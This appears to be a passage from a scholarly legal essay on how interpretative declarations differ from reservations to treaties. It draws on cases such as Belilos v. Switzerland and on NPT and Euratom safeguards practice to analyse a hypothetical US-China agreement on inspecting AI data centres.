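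Kühner (1983), in *Die auslegende Erklärung der Schweiz zu Art. 6 Abs. 3 lit. e*, a commentary on the case, explains why a state might choose a declaration over a formal reservation. In 1974 no court had interpreted the provision on interpreters, so Switzerland could not tell whether its practice complied. A reservation would have been unnecessary if it did, while a declaration covered both possibilities.

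Kühner accepted the result but was wary of relying on what a government privately intended. Only the declaring state reliably knows what it intended, and other states have to rely on the text, so Kühner argued that unclear wording should count against the declaring state. He also doubted that other states should have to know what ministers had told their own parliament. This objection would be stronger for a security treaty, because legislators may hear the real reasons for a declaration in a classified briefing.

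The second case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). The Lausanne police reported a student, Marlène Belilos, for taking part in an unauthorised march in April 1981, and the city's Police Board, a single municipal official, eventually fined her 120 francs. She denied having been there, and her former husband testified that they had been in a café together. The higher courts could review whether the Board had acted lawfully but could not fully re-examine the facts.

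The Convention guarantees a hearing by an independent tribunal. In its declaration, Switzerland interpreted this guarantee as intended solely to ensure "ultimate control by the judiciary" over the decisions of public authorities. Belilos argued that the statement was only a declaration and could not take away her right. The government argued that it was a "qualified" declaration with the force of a reservation, because only a reservation could defeat her claim.

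The Commission sided with Belilos on this point. It reasoned that when a state files reservations and interpretative declarations together, a declaration will count as a reservation only in exceptional cases. This is hard to reconcile with Temeltasch, where the Commission had classified a declaration from the same Swiss instrument as a reservation.

In *Belilos v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the declaration's content as well as its title and found that Switzerland had meant to remove certain proceedings from the scope of the guarantee. Swiss documents showed that the government had first considered a formal reservation and later changed the name. The Court therefore assessed the declaration as it would a reservation. Judge Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the result but not with treating the declaration as a reservation, in an opinion published in the Court's *Case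 of Belilos v. Switzerland Concurring Opinion of Judge De Meyer* (1988).

The Court accepted Switzerland's argument that its declaration was a reservation, but held that the reservation was invalid and that Switzerland had violated the Convention. The Convention prohibited reservations of a general character and required each one to include a brief statement of the domestic law it protected. The Court could not tell from the phrase "ultimate control by the judiciary" which disputes Switzerland had excluded, or whether judges had to be able to review the facts. The declaration also lacked the required statement of the law. The government argued that it would have had to list provisions from 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure and 26 of civil procedure, but the Court held that practical difficulty did not excuse the omission.

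The requirement to state the domestic law was particular to this Convention, but under the Guide, a reservation to any treaty has to be clear enough for others to assess whether it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government that words a statement vaguely so that it passes as an interpretation may find that the vagueness makes it invalid as a reservation.

### What changes after reclassification

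Once a tribunal or another party treats a declaration as a reservation, it must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice introduced this requirement in its 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention, and the Vienna Convention later adopted it. Under the Guide, a reservation fails this test if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that undermines the treaty's reason for existing.

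If an agreement depends on verification, a statement that excluded all foreign inspection would almost certainly be incompatible with the agreement's object and purpose. A limit on the size of inspection teams would probably be compatible if the teams could still do their work. An exemption for military sites is harder to judge, because it depends on what share of the relevant hardware the military holds and whether the other parties could check it by other means.

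If a treaty prohibits reservations, the Guide presumes that a state's declaration about the treaty is not a reservation, unless it purports to change the legal effect of a provision (1.3.3). France came close to doing this in 1965. It could not make a reservation to Article 2 of the Continental Shelf Convention, so it declared that "sedentary species" must be read as excluding crustaceans, apart from one kind of crab. Britain did not comment on this declaration, and the arbitrators did not have to classify it. If a tribunal did find such a declaration to be a reservation, the treaty's prohibition would make it void.

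A government may file an interpretative declaration three years after ratification, but if the statement is really a reservation, the restrictions on late reservations apply and can prevent it from taking effect.

A valid reservation that another party accepts also changes that party's duties. If a state excludes its military sites from inspection, the accepting state need not open its own military sites to the reserving state, unless the nature of the obligation rules out reciprocal treatment. An interpretative declaration does not modify either side's duties. A government that wants a mutual exemption may therefore prefer to make an explicit reservation.

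Some treaties have few negotiating states, each of which agreed to join only because all the others would apply the whole text. A reservation to such a treaty needs every party's acceptance, so a single objection can prevent the reserving state from becoming a party (4.1.2 and 4.3.4). An AI agreement that began with the United States, China and a few others might well be such a treaty.

Other parties cannot make a reservation permissible by accepting it if the treaty or its object and purpose rules it out. A United Nations document from the work on the Guide quotes the view behind this rule, that permissibility is "essentially an issue of treaty interpretation" and does not depend on whether other parties like the reservation as policy. Judge Valticos, in an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, pointed out that even under the European Convention nobody systematically reviewed reservations, or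 declarations that were "often reservations in disguise", until a complaint raised the issue. Where no tribunal can give a binding answer, each party decides for itself whether a reservation is permissible, and the parties may disagree.

### Whether the state stays bound

An invalid reservation has no legal effect, but lawyers disagree about what this means for the state that made it. The Swiss government set out three possible answers in its argument to the Court in Belilos, as Wildhaber recounts. Suppose that a state joins an inspection treaty with a reservation excluding its military sites, and that the reservation turns out to be invalid:

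| View | Is the state a party? | Must it admit inspectors to military sites? |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation was part of the state's consent | No | No, and it has no other duties under the treaty |
| The reservation can be removed from the state's consent | Yes | Yes |
| The provision is suspended | Yes | No, because the inspection provision does not apply to it, at least until it rewrites the reservation |

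Supporters of the first view argue that a state can be bound only by what it has agreed to, and this state never agreed to inspections of its military sites. Supporters of the second, which lawyers call severance, argue that a state should not escape a whole treaty, or gain an exemption, by filing a statement the treaty did not allow. Under the third view, the state stays in the treaty but benefits from its invalid reservation, because it still avoids the inspection duty.

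In Belilos the Court chose severance with almost no explanation. It held that Switzerland was "beyond doubt" bound by the Convention regardless of the declaration, and noted that Switzerland regarded itself as bound. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also supported severance as the normal result. The United States replied that its reservations were integral to its consent and could not be severed. Britain also objected, arguing that a state whose reservation was fundamentally incompatible with a treaty had not become a party.

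The International Law Commission moved towards a compromise. Its 1997 preliminary conclusions left it to the reserving state to remedy an invalid reservation, for example by changing or withdrawing it or by giving up membership (Pellet and Müller 2011, *Reservations to Human Rights Treaties*). Under the 2011 Guide, the outcome depends on the state's intention. The state is presumed to remain bound without the reservation unless it shows that it intended otherwise, and it can announce at any time that it does not accept the treaty on those terms. If a treaty monitoring body says the reservation is invalid, a state that wants to leave for this reason should say so within twelve months.

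The presumption is therefore weaker than it first appears. It stops a state from staying in the agreement while keeping an exemption it was never entitled to, but a state that is prepared to leave can still do so.

### How far the human rights rulings carry over

This method of classifying declarations carries over well to security treaties because it does not assume anything special about human rights. The Commission in Temeltasch relied on the Vienna Convention's general definition of a reservation, and the arbitrators in the Channel case applied the same definition to a boundary dispute between two governments.

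Severance is more doubtful in an AI agreement. In Temeltasch the Commission stressed that states drew up the European Convention to establish a common public order, rather than to exchange reciprocal rights in pursuit of their national interests. Wildhaber cites the legal scholar Susan Marks, who explains Belilos partly by this difference. Removing Switzerland's declaration did not upset a bargain with any other state, whereas the same step in a reciprocal treaty could lead to conflicts and withdrawals. The Convention also had a court that made the final decision on whether a reservation was valid. A government accepts inspections of its data centres in return for inspections of its rivals', and it may not have agreed to let any court decide the terms.

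There is still a case for severance, which would keep inspections intact for everyone. The Guide's presumption applies to treaties in general, not only to those on human rights. Some verification duties also resemble human rights duties in that a state owes them to all the parties together. If one state closes its military data centres to inspectors, every other party loses confidence in the limits, and a rival closing its own in return does little to help.

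That benefit depends on the state remaining in the treaty, and even Switzerland came close to leaving. After Belilos, its upper house voted 16 to 15 against a member's proposal to provisionally denounce the Convention and restate the declaration as a valid reservation. The government accepted the ruling for criminal cases but filed a new declaration for civil ones, supported by a list of seven federal and 523 cantonal provisions. The dispute in Belilos was over a fine of 120 francs. A ruling that a nuclear power had to admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre, against the express terms on which its legislature had approved the treaty, would strain its membership much more.

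For a security treaty, the presumption in favour of severance is best seen as a default for states that have not made their position clear. A government can remove much of the uncertainty by saying, when it files its statement, whether it would still accept the treaty if the statement proved invalid. But if it says it would not, its consent is conditional, and the rules for reservations apply from the start.

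## How other parties' answers decide a declaration's weight

A government avoids the rules on reservations if its statement is purely interpretative, but it has only told the other parties what it thinks the treaty means. How much its view counts in a later dispute depends largely on how they respond.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, are the only parties to a treaty that gives inspectors "access to a suspected site", the phrase used in Article X of the draft agreement. When A ratifies, it declares that it understands "access" to cover the buildings and the machines in them, but not the operators' activity logs. Five years later, inspectors ask for the logs at one of A's data centres, A refuses, and the parties take the question to a tribunal.

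### Filing, changing and withdrawing a declaration

The Guide to Practice requires A's declaration to come from someone with authority to adopt or authenticate the treaty's text, or to express A's consent to be bound by it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority because of their office, while other officials normally need a document that confers it, so a general who explains A's reading to inspectors is not making an interpretative declaration.

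A reservation must be in writing, but the Guide only recommends this for a declaration. It would be unwise for A to rely on a speech, since the parties could spend the later dispute arguing about what its delegate had said.

The Guide (Centre for International Law copy) recommends circulating written declarations in the same way as reservations. A sends its declaration to the depositary, which forwards it to the other parties and to any state entitled to join. If there is no depositary, A sends it to those states directly. The declaration counts as communicated to a state only when that state receives it, and if A sends it by email, A has to confirm it with a formal note. The depositary can query the form of a declaration but does not rule on whether A has read the treaty correctly.

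A state can usually file an interpretative declaration at any time, but a treaty may restrict declarations to certain times, such as signature or ratification. A state that misses those times can file late only if no other contracting party objects. A declaration made at signature does not need to be confirmed at ratification, although a reservation normally does.

Unless the treaty provides otherwise, A can also change or withdraw its declaration at any time. In *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties*, Pellet (2010) proposed a rule to stop a state from invoking an interpretation contrary to its own declaration, arguing that good faith does not allow a state to "blow hot and cold". One member of the International Law Commission opposed the proposal and pointed out that the state could withdraw or modify its declaration at any time (International Law Commission, *Summary records of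 the second part of the sixty-second session*, 2010).

The final Guide protects only states that have relied on a declaration. Suppose A had declared that "access" included logs, and B had therefore opened its own logs to inspectors. If A then withdrew its declaration, B could argue that the withdrawal should not count against B.

### How the United States and China attach declarations

In the United States, the President can propose understandings when submitting a treaty, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can add others when it drafts the resolution of consent. Senators can amend the resolution by a simple majority, although the resolution itself needs two-thirds. A bare majority can therefore attach an interpretation that American negotiators never raised with the other side. Just over a third of senators can also obtain one by threatening to vote against the treaty without it.

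After the Senate consents, the President can still decline to ratify, but cannot ratify and leave out an understanding the Senate required. The Senate's resolution usually separates the statements that must go into the instrument of ratification, where the other parties will see them, from those that are instructions for the President.

The Senate sometimes also requires a separate notice. When it consented to the Convention against Torture in 1990, it told the President that, before ratifying, he must notify other states that the Convention did not require or authorise anything the US Constitution prohibits. The United Nations received this notice for circulation in June 1994, and the United States deposited its ratification that October.

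The Senate's approval does not give an understanding any special authority abroad. In a 1964 debate that Pellet quotes, the Israeli jurist Shabtai Rosenne used a Senate understanding as an example of a unilateral interpretation that could not bind the parties.

In China, the Foreign Ministry and any other ministry involved send a signed treaty to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The State Council examines it and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If the Standing Committee wants to attach a declaration, it includes the text in its decision to approve ratification. The President then ratifies the treaty in accordance with that decision.

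The Standing Committee included four statements in its May 1996 decision approving the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. One concerned innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's territorial waters. In it, the Committee stated that the Convention did not affect a coastal state's right to require warships to ask permission or give notice first. The Convention does not mention such a requirement, and the United States and others reject this reading.

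The State Council generally proposes the wording of a Chinese declaration, so the text is likely to match China's negotiating position. An American understanding is harder to predict, because a senator may suggest it long after the talks end.

A state cannot disown its declaration by showing that it broke its own approval rules. If an American president filed an understanding that the Senate had never seen, the other parties could still treat it as the United States' interpretation of the treaty.

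### Approval, opposition and recharacterization

Any party to the treaty, or any state entitled to join it, can answer a declaration. The Guide sets no deadline for answers but recommends that states give them in writing, with reasons.

Governments hardly ever approve another state's declaration. Pellet (2008), in *Thirteenth report on reservations to treaties*, found very few examples. In one, Egypt declared that the rules in its 1979 peace treaty with Israel on passage through the Strait of Tiran and the Gulf of Aqaba fitted within the Law of the Sea Convention. Israel replied that this was consistent with its own view. Pellet wondered whether the two governments had agreed on their statements beforehand.

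Opposition is more common. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force, and Syria declared that "force" included economic and political pressure. Britain replied that this did not reflect what the negotiating conference had concluded. Malta read the Law of the Sea Convention as making an equidistant line the boundary wherever neighbours had not agreed on one. Tunisia rejected this reading, arguing that the text did not apply such a line automatically.

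A state that opposes a declaration often offers its own reading. Italy did so in response to India, stating that a coastal state had no right to be notified of foreign military exercises in its exclusive economic zone (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore) or to authorise them. Italy added that its statement answered all past and future declarations on the subject. A party to an inspection treaty could likewise reject a narrow reading of "access" once, without having to watch for every new declaration that repeated it.

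Opposing an interpretative declaration has a more limited effect than objecting to a reservation. A state that objects to a reservation can prevent the treaty from entering into force between itself and the reserving state. The Guide gives no such option to a state that opposes a declaration, so the treaty continues to apply between two states that disagree about what it means.

A party may instead treat a declaration as a reservation under the test described earlier. In 2001, China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights with a statement that the right to form and join trade unions would apply in China consistently with Chinese law. The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden replied that this was in substance a reservation.

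A party can also insist that a statement is only a declaration. Norway took note of a French statement on a treaty about pollution from ships, on the understanding that the statement was not a reservation. Pellet counts this among the positive answers, but Norway accepted the statement as a declaration without clearly endorsing France's reading of the treaty.

### Why silence is not consent

Under the Vienna Convention, a state normally counts as accepting a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of being notified or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. Interpretative declarations have no such rule. The Guide says that nobody should presume approval or opposition, or infer approval from silence alone.

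The difference makes sense because an accepted reservation changes what two states owe each other, so both need to know their obligations fairly soon. A declaration does not change their duties, so a government should be able to ignore it safely. If silence counted as consent, a state could improve its legal position by filing dozens of declarations and waiting, and small foreign ministries would have to answer them all.

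During the negotiation of the Vienna Convention in 1968, Hungary proposed that the definition of a reservation include statements that interpret a treaty. Pellet recounts that Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist who had led the drafting for the Commission, warned against this, saying that states usually made interpretative declarations to avoid becoming entangled in the law on reservations. The conference did not adopt the proposal.

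States still try to use other parties' silence as an argument. In 1999, Yugoslavia sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over NATO's bombing campaign and accused it of breaching the Genocide Convention. When the United States joined the Convention, it had filed an understanding that acts in armed conflict were not genocide without the specific intent the Convention requires. It cited this understanding in the case and pointed out that Yugoslavia had never objected to it.

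The Court did not rule on this argument, because the United States had also filed a reservation requiring its specific consent before anyone could bring a case against it under the Genocide Convention. Yugoslavia had not objected to the reservation either. The Court noted this, applied the reservation and dismissed the case.

Silence is therefore risky when it is unclear whether a statement is a declaration or a reservation. If B does not respond to A's statement about logs and the tribunal later finds the statement was a permissible reservation, B may have accepted it. A government that suspects a reservation should object within twelve months, even though it could oppose an interpretative declaration at any time.

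In exceptional cases, an interpreter can infer from a state's conduct that it approves or opposes another state's declaration. If B's officials withheld logs from inspectors and cited A's declaration as the reason, B could hardly claim that it had never taken a position on it.

### Where the Vienna Convention admits a declaration

Under guideline 4.7.1 of the Guide, an interpretative declaration does not modify treaty obligations. An interpreter may consider it, along with any approval or opposition from other parties, when working out what the treaty means. If the tribunal decides that "access" includes logs, A must hand them over despite its declaration.

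Article 31 of the Vienna Convention contains the general rule of interpretation. An interpreter reads the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Other material can also count under Articles 31 and 32:

| Provision | Material an interpreter can use | What the other parties must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31(2)(a) | An agreement made in connection with the treaty's conclusion | All the parties made the agreement |
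| Article 31(2)(b) | A document that one or more parties made in connection with the treaty's conclusion | The others accepted it "as an instrument related to the treaty" |
| Article 31(3)(a) | A later agreement on how to interpret or apply the treaty | The parties agreed |
| Article 31(3)(b) | Later practice in applying the treaty | Their practice establishes that they agree on the meaning |
| Article 32 | Supplementary material, including records of the negotiations and the circumstances in which the treaty was concluded | No agreement is needed |

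An interpreter can use Article 32 to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but can use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. By contrast, Sorel and Boré Eveno (2011) emphasise in *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention* that the paragraphs within Article 31 have no order of priority.

China and the United States would probably apply the same rules, even though the United States never ratified the Convention. Dörr writes in *General rule of interpretation* (2012) that American diplomats, and American courts in most decisions, treat these provisions as customary law.

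If all the other parties approve a declaration, it clearly falls within Article 31. If none of them has approved it, lawyers disagree about which provision lets an interpreter consider it. They disagree mainly about what Article 31(2)(b) requires the other parties to accept.

Gardiner (2015), in *Treaty Interpretation*, argues that the other parties need only accept that the document is related to the treaty, not agree with what it says. If they had to agree, the result would be an agreement on meaning, which Articles 31(2)(a) and 31(3)(a) already cover, and Article 31(2)(b) would be largely redundant. On this view, an interpreter should take account of a declaration filed with an instrument of ratification, and can then decide how much weight it deserves.

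Dörr requires more because he treats Article 31(2) as a way for all the parties to settle the meaning together. In his view, a state that relies on its own declaration must show that the others accepted the interpretation in it. They can accept informally or tacitly, but a mere failure to object is not enough. The Italian scholar Rosario Sapienza likewise thinks the other parties must consent to the use of the interpretation.

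Pellet doubted, at first glance, that an unapproved declaration fell under either article. But he thought it could confirm a meaning the interpreter had reached by other means, because it was evidence of one party's intention. The German scholar Monika Heymann also excludes such declarations from Article 31 but would allow them, under certain conditions, as an indication of the parties' common intention.

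A declaration made at ratification may not fall under Article 32. The text is final by then, so the declaration is not part of the negotiating record. It might count among the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion, but only if "conclusion" includes ratification. Gardiner finds that the Vienna Convention uses the word inconsistently, sometimes for a single moment and sometimes for a longer process. A statement that A's delegates made during the negotiations and that appeared in the conference records would fit Article 32 much more easily.

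Gardiner has the better argument from the wording, since his reading gives Article 31(2)(b) a separate function. But he does not fully explain how silent parties show that they accept a declaration as related to the treaty. The final Guide refers to the "general rule of interpretation", which points to Article 31, but does not specify which paragraph.

The choice matters most when the text is open to more than one reading. Under Gardiner's approach, the tribunal considers A's declaration while deciding what "access" means, whereas under Pellet's it uses the declaration only to support a conclusion reached on other grounds. A's view cannot prevail over a clear text under either approach.

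Courts have given unilateral declarations little influence. When Romania joined the Law of the Sea Convention, it declared that uninhabited islands without economic life could not affect sea boundaries between mainland coasts. It later disputed its sea boundary with Ukraine, which owned a small island off the Danube delta. In 2009, the International Court of Justice held that Romania's declaration "as such has no bearing" on the Court's interpretation. Romania still got much of what it wanted, because the Court gave the island no effect on the boundary beyond its twelve-mile territorial sea.

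The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in Krombach v. France (2001), where it cited a French declaration to support its view that states could limit criminal appeals to points of law. However, the Court had already relied on state practice and its own earlier decisions, and it still found that France had violated the right of appeal.

A declaration can carry more weight when it counts against the state that made it, because a state has little reason to exaggerate its own obligations. In its 1950 opinion on South West Africa, the International Court of Justice gave considerable weight to South Africa's statements acknowledging its duties under its mandate to administer the territory. If A had declared that "access" included logs, the tribunal would probably find this more persuasive than a declaration that excluded them.

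### One declaration and four outcomes

The tribunal in the example would start with the phrase "access to a suspected site". A could argue that a site consists of buildings and equipment, and that a right to enter it does not include a right to read every record kept there. Its opponents could reply that the treaty exists to detect prohibited training runs, which inspectors may be unable to do without logs. Both readings are plausible, so the other parties' answers to A's declaration could influence which one the tribunal adopts.

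If B and C both approve the declaration in writing, the tribunal will almost certainly accept that the logs are excluded, because the three states have agreed on what their treaty means. The agreement falls under Article 31(2) if they reached it in connection with the treaty's conclusion, and otherwise under Article 31(3)(a), but Gardiner sees no practical difference between the two. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, for example, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The United States declared that the pact did not affect the right of self-defence, and the other contracting states approved.

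Even unanimous approval may not settle every case. Pellet's draft said that such approval "constitutes" an agreement on interpretation, while the final Guide says only that it "may constitute" one. Gardiner urges caution if an agreed reading appears to change the treaty without using its amendment procedure. This should not be a problem for A, because excluding logs is a possible meaning of the existing words. If the treaty expressly mentioned logs, the three states would be amending it by agreeing to exclude them.

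Suppose instead that B approves and C says nothing. A and B now share an interpretation, but they cannot impose it on C just because they are the majority. If C brings the case, the tribunal can treat B's approval as further evidence of what the parties meant, though probably not decisive evidence. B would be in a weaker position if it demanded A's logs itself. Pellet argued that a state which approves a declaration must not later invoke a different reading against the state that made it. The final Guide does not contain this rule, but a tribunal could reach the same result from the general duty of good faith.

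This outcome would be awkward for an inspectorate that served all three states. If A had to show its logs to C but not to B, inspectors would need to collect the logs for C and withhold them from B.

If B opposes the declaration and C is silent, A cannot claim that the parties agree. B's answer does not establish that logs are included either, because it is only one state's opinion. The tribunal would have to decide mainly from the treaty's wording and purpose, and A would lose whatever support an unopposed declaration might have given it. The declaration might still help show that A acted honestly, but it would not excuse a breach.

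If B and C both stay silent, the tribunal has only A's view and cannot presume that they agreed with it. It might mention the declaration if it had already concluded that "access" did not include logs, much as the European Court did in Krombach.

The parties' conduct after ratification can change this last outcome. If inspectors visit all three states for years, every host withholds its logs, and nobody complains, A could argue under Article 31(3)(b) that their practice shows an agreement. B might answer that inspectors had never needed the logs before. B could have avoided the argument by sending a short note of opposition when it first received A's declaration.

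### Treaties between two states

A "reservation" to a two-party treaty is an offer to renegotiate. Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty on data-centre inspections, and the Senate then consents only on condition that military sites are exempt. If China agrees, the terms change. If China refuses, the United States has to drop the condition or go without the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, some might accept the condition as a reservation while others objected.

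A conditional declaration puts China in much the same position. If the United States will ratify only on the basis that "access" excludes logs, China must accept that reading or lose the treaty.

An ordinary interpretative declaration does not force this choice, because the treaty can enter into force whether or not China agrees with the declaration. If China accepts the American reading, it becomes an authentic interpretation. Only those who can change a rule can give one, which in a two-party treaty means both parties together. In a passage Gardiner quotes, the Commission wrote that the parties' agreed interpretation prevails and takes on "the nature of a treaty, regardless of its form".

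A Canadian tax case shows how one government's explanation can gain this kind of support. The US Treasury published a technical explanation of a 1980 tax treaty with Canada and later revised it. A few months after the treaty entered into force in 1984, Canada's finance department confirmed that the revised version accurately reflected what the negotiators had understood. In Coblentz v. Canada (1996), the Canadian Federal Court of Appeal used the explanation to help decide whether Canada could tax a lump-sum pension payment. The taxpayer argued that the explanation could not override the treaty's ordinary meaning, but the court found that it clarified the text without contradicting it.

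An agreed interpretation applies only to the treaty the parties made it for. If the United States and China agreed on the meaning of "access" in a two-party treaty and later joined a treaty with more parties that used the same word, a tribunal would not necessarily give the word the same meaning there.

If China rejects the American declaration or does not answer it, there is no authentic interpretation, and there are no other parties whose answers could support either reading. Unless the treaty lets a tribunal or another body decide, each government can keep applying its own reading, and the disagreement may have no practical effect until inspectors ask for the logs.

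## Declarations in nuclear and chemical inspection treaties

International inspectors have worked in nuclear plants for more than half a century and in chemical plants since 1997. Several governments attached statements about what inspectors may do when they joined the treaties that provide for these inspections, because they feared that trade secrets would leak or that rivals would use inspections to spy. Governments would have the same fears about inspections of their data centres.

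### Euratom and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III left the details to agreements that states would negotiate with the Agency, alone or in groups. The first governments to sign therefore accepted a duty to undergo inspection before its detailed terms were written.

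Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already inspected nuclear material in West Germany and Italy, two of its six member states. France, another member, had nuclear weapons and stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1992. The other five feared that the International Atomic Energy Agency would duplicate or displace Euratom's work, and that their nuclear industries would bear an inspection burden that French companies escaped.

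When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, it made a 19-point statement, which appears in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). West Germany understood that the IAEA and Euratom would conclude an agreement based on "the principle of verification", meaning that the IAEA would check Euratom's findings and leave Euratom's system in place. It insisted that safeguards apply only to "source" and "special fissionable" material (mainly uranium, thorium and plutonium) and concentrate on certain strategic points. It also stated that the two terms for material would keep their existing meaning in the IAEA's Statute unless West Germany expressly accepted a change. Italy had made similar points when it signed in January 1969.

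In a longer note, reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), West Germany argued that a state had to accept safeguards on a facility outside its territory only if it had "dominant and effective control" over that facility.

Along with these readings, West Germany announced that it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement that met its main points. They signed one in April 1973, and Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM*, calls this an essential precondition for West German ratification. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973*, the bill that put the agreement to the West German parliament, lists seven states as parties alongside the two organisations. Five of them, including West Germany and Italy,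 deposited their NPT ratifications on 2 May 1975.

The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977, the date the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor gives for Italy's safeguards. The NPT allows 18 months from the start of negotiations. Even if that period is counted from the five states' ratification, they missed the deadline by more than three months.

West Germany and Italy got most of what they had asked for. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system, partly by taking its own measurements. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which its board approved in 1971, also provides that an addition to the list of nuclear materials binds a state only if that state accepts it. West Germany had also claimed that each party could decide for itself which equipment fell under the treaty's export controls. A group of supplier countries, including West Germany, addressed that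 question by publishing a common list in 1974.

It is unclear how much of this the declarations achieved. The NPT's preamble already mentioned strategic points, and other industrial countries wanted similar limits. West Germany's refusal to ratify without an agreement probably had more influence than its interpretation of the text, because the Agency could have ignored a declaration but could not have inspected a country that stayed outside the treaty.

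Because the limits concentrated routine inspections on declared material at agreed points, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre in the 1980s without discovering the secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states had to accept it separately. West Germany and Italy did not cause the failure in Iraq, although the inspection system had worked much as they wanted it to.

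### Answers to the NPT declarations

West Germany's declaration at ratification was much shorter than its 1969 statement. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) prints the declaration in three languages, which differ on an important word. The German text summarises the *Voraussetzungen* (which can mean "assumptions" or "preconditions") on which West Germany was becoming a party. The English translation has "understanding" and the French has *conditions*. A lawyer reading only the French version could reasonably classify the statement as a conditional interpretative declaration, whereas the English version looks like an ordinary one. Since West Germany wrote the German text, a tribunal would have to start from the ambiguous German word.

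The same volume contains no reply to West Germany, but it includes an American reply to Italy about peaceful nuclear explosives rather than inspections. The NPT bans nuclear weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices", which include explosives for digging canals or releasing gas. Italy had declared that if technology ever produced peaceful devices distinct from weapons, the ban on making and using them would no longer apply.

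In August 1975, the United States answered that any foreseeable nuclear explosive could serve as a weapon and that the treaty prohibited all of them. It considered Italy bound by every term "without exception". According to the Wilson Center's summary of an Italian diplomatic cable, *MAE Cable on Italian Ratification of the NPT* (1976), Britain also disagreed with Italy's reading. In 1968, Mexico had foreseen the same technical possibility as Italy, but it declared that the parties would have to amend the treaty if such devices became possible.

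The United States also noted in its reply that Italy had attached its declaration to the ratification it deposited in London but not to the one it deposited in Washington. The NPT has three depositary governments, so a state could leave different records with each, which a single depositary would have prevented. The United States knew Italy's views from a separate statement and answered them anyway.

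Several signatories referred in their declarations to a promise that does not appear in the NPT. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but the United States and Britain had offered to admit IAEA inspectors to their civilian facilities. West Germany called this promise vitally important when it signed and again when it ratified. Japan also cited the promise, noting that it excluded only activities directly related to national security. The declarations kept the promise on record but could not make it binding. Britain's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1978, and the American agreement followed in 1980.

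Japan's statement also shows how special terms for one party can spread. Japan said its safeguards agreement must not put it at a disadvantage compared with other parties, whether they negotiated individually or together. The obvious comparison was with Euratom. Japan also wanted the Agency to use national accounting systems as much as possible and to prevent leaks of industrial secrets. It did not ratify until 1976. In an AI agreement, a concession to one country's cloud companies would probably lead their competitors to make similar demands.

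### Iran and design information

The European governments stated their readings before they were bound. Iran raised its objection after accepting the duty.

A state must give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear facility so that inspectors can plan how to monitor it. The deadline appears in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document that accompanies a safeguards agreement. The original 1976 version normally required the information 180 days before nuclear material first entered the facility, so a state could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. In 1992, the IAEA's board called for states to provide the information as soon as they decide to build, a rule known as modified Code 3.1.

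Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, after a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz was exposed. In March 2007, in response to pressure from the UN Security Council, it announced that it was suspending the modified version and returning to the 1976 version. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that, under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Subsidiary Arrangements could be changed only if both sides agreed, and that the agreement contained no procedure for one side to suspend them.

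Almost immediately, Iran used the dispute to justify refusing visits to a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak, and inspectors did not get back in until August 2009. That September, Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, which it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. No nuclear material had entered the plant, so Iran maintained that it was giving notice earlier than the old code required. Under the modified code, it should have told the Agency when it decided to build. Iran resumed the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped applying it again in February 2021.

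The two sides disagreed about whether modified Code 3.1 still applied, not about what it meant, so an interpretative declaration could not have settled the dispute. But if Iran had said in 2003 that its acceptance depended on a parliamentary vote, the Agency could have refused the condition or pressed for the vote. By 2007, Iran had already accepted the deadline, and construction at Fordow was under way or about to begin. The wider dispute over Iranian safeguards has continued, and at the NPT review conference in May, Italy (2026) was still urging Iran to keep to its safeguards agreement.

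### Inspections and reservations in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and had 193 parties by July 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Parties declare their relevant military and industrial sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to check the declarations.

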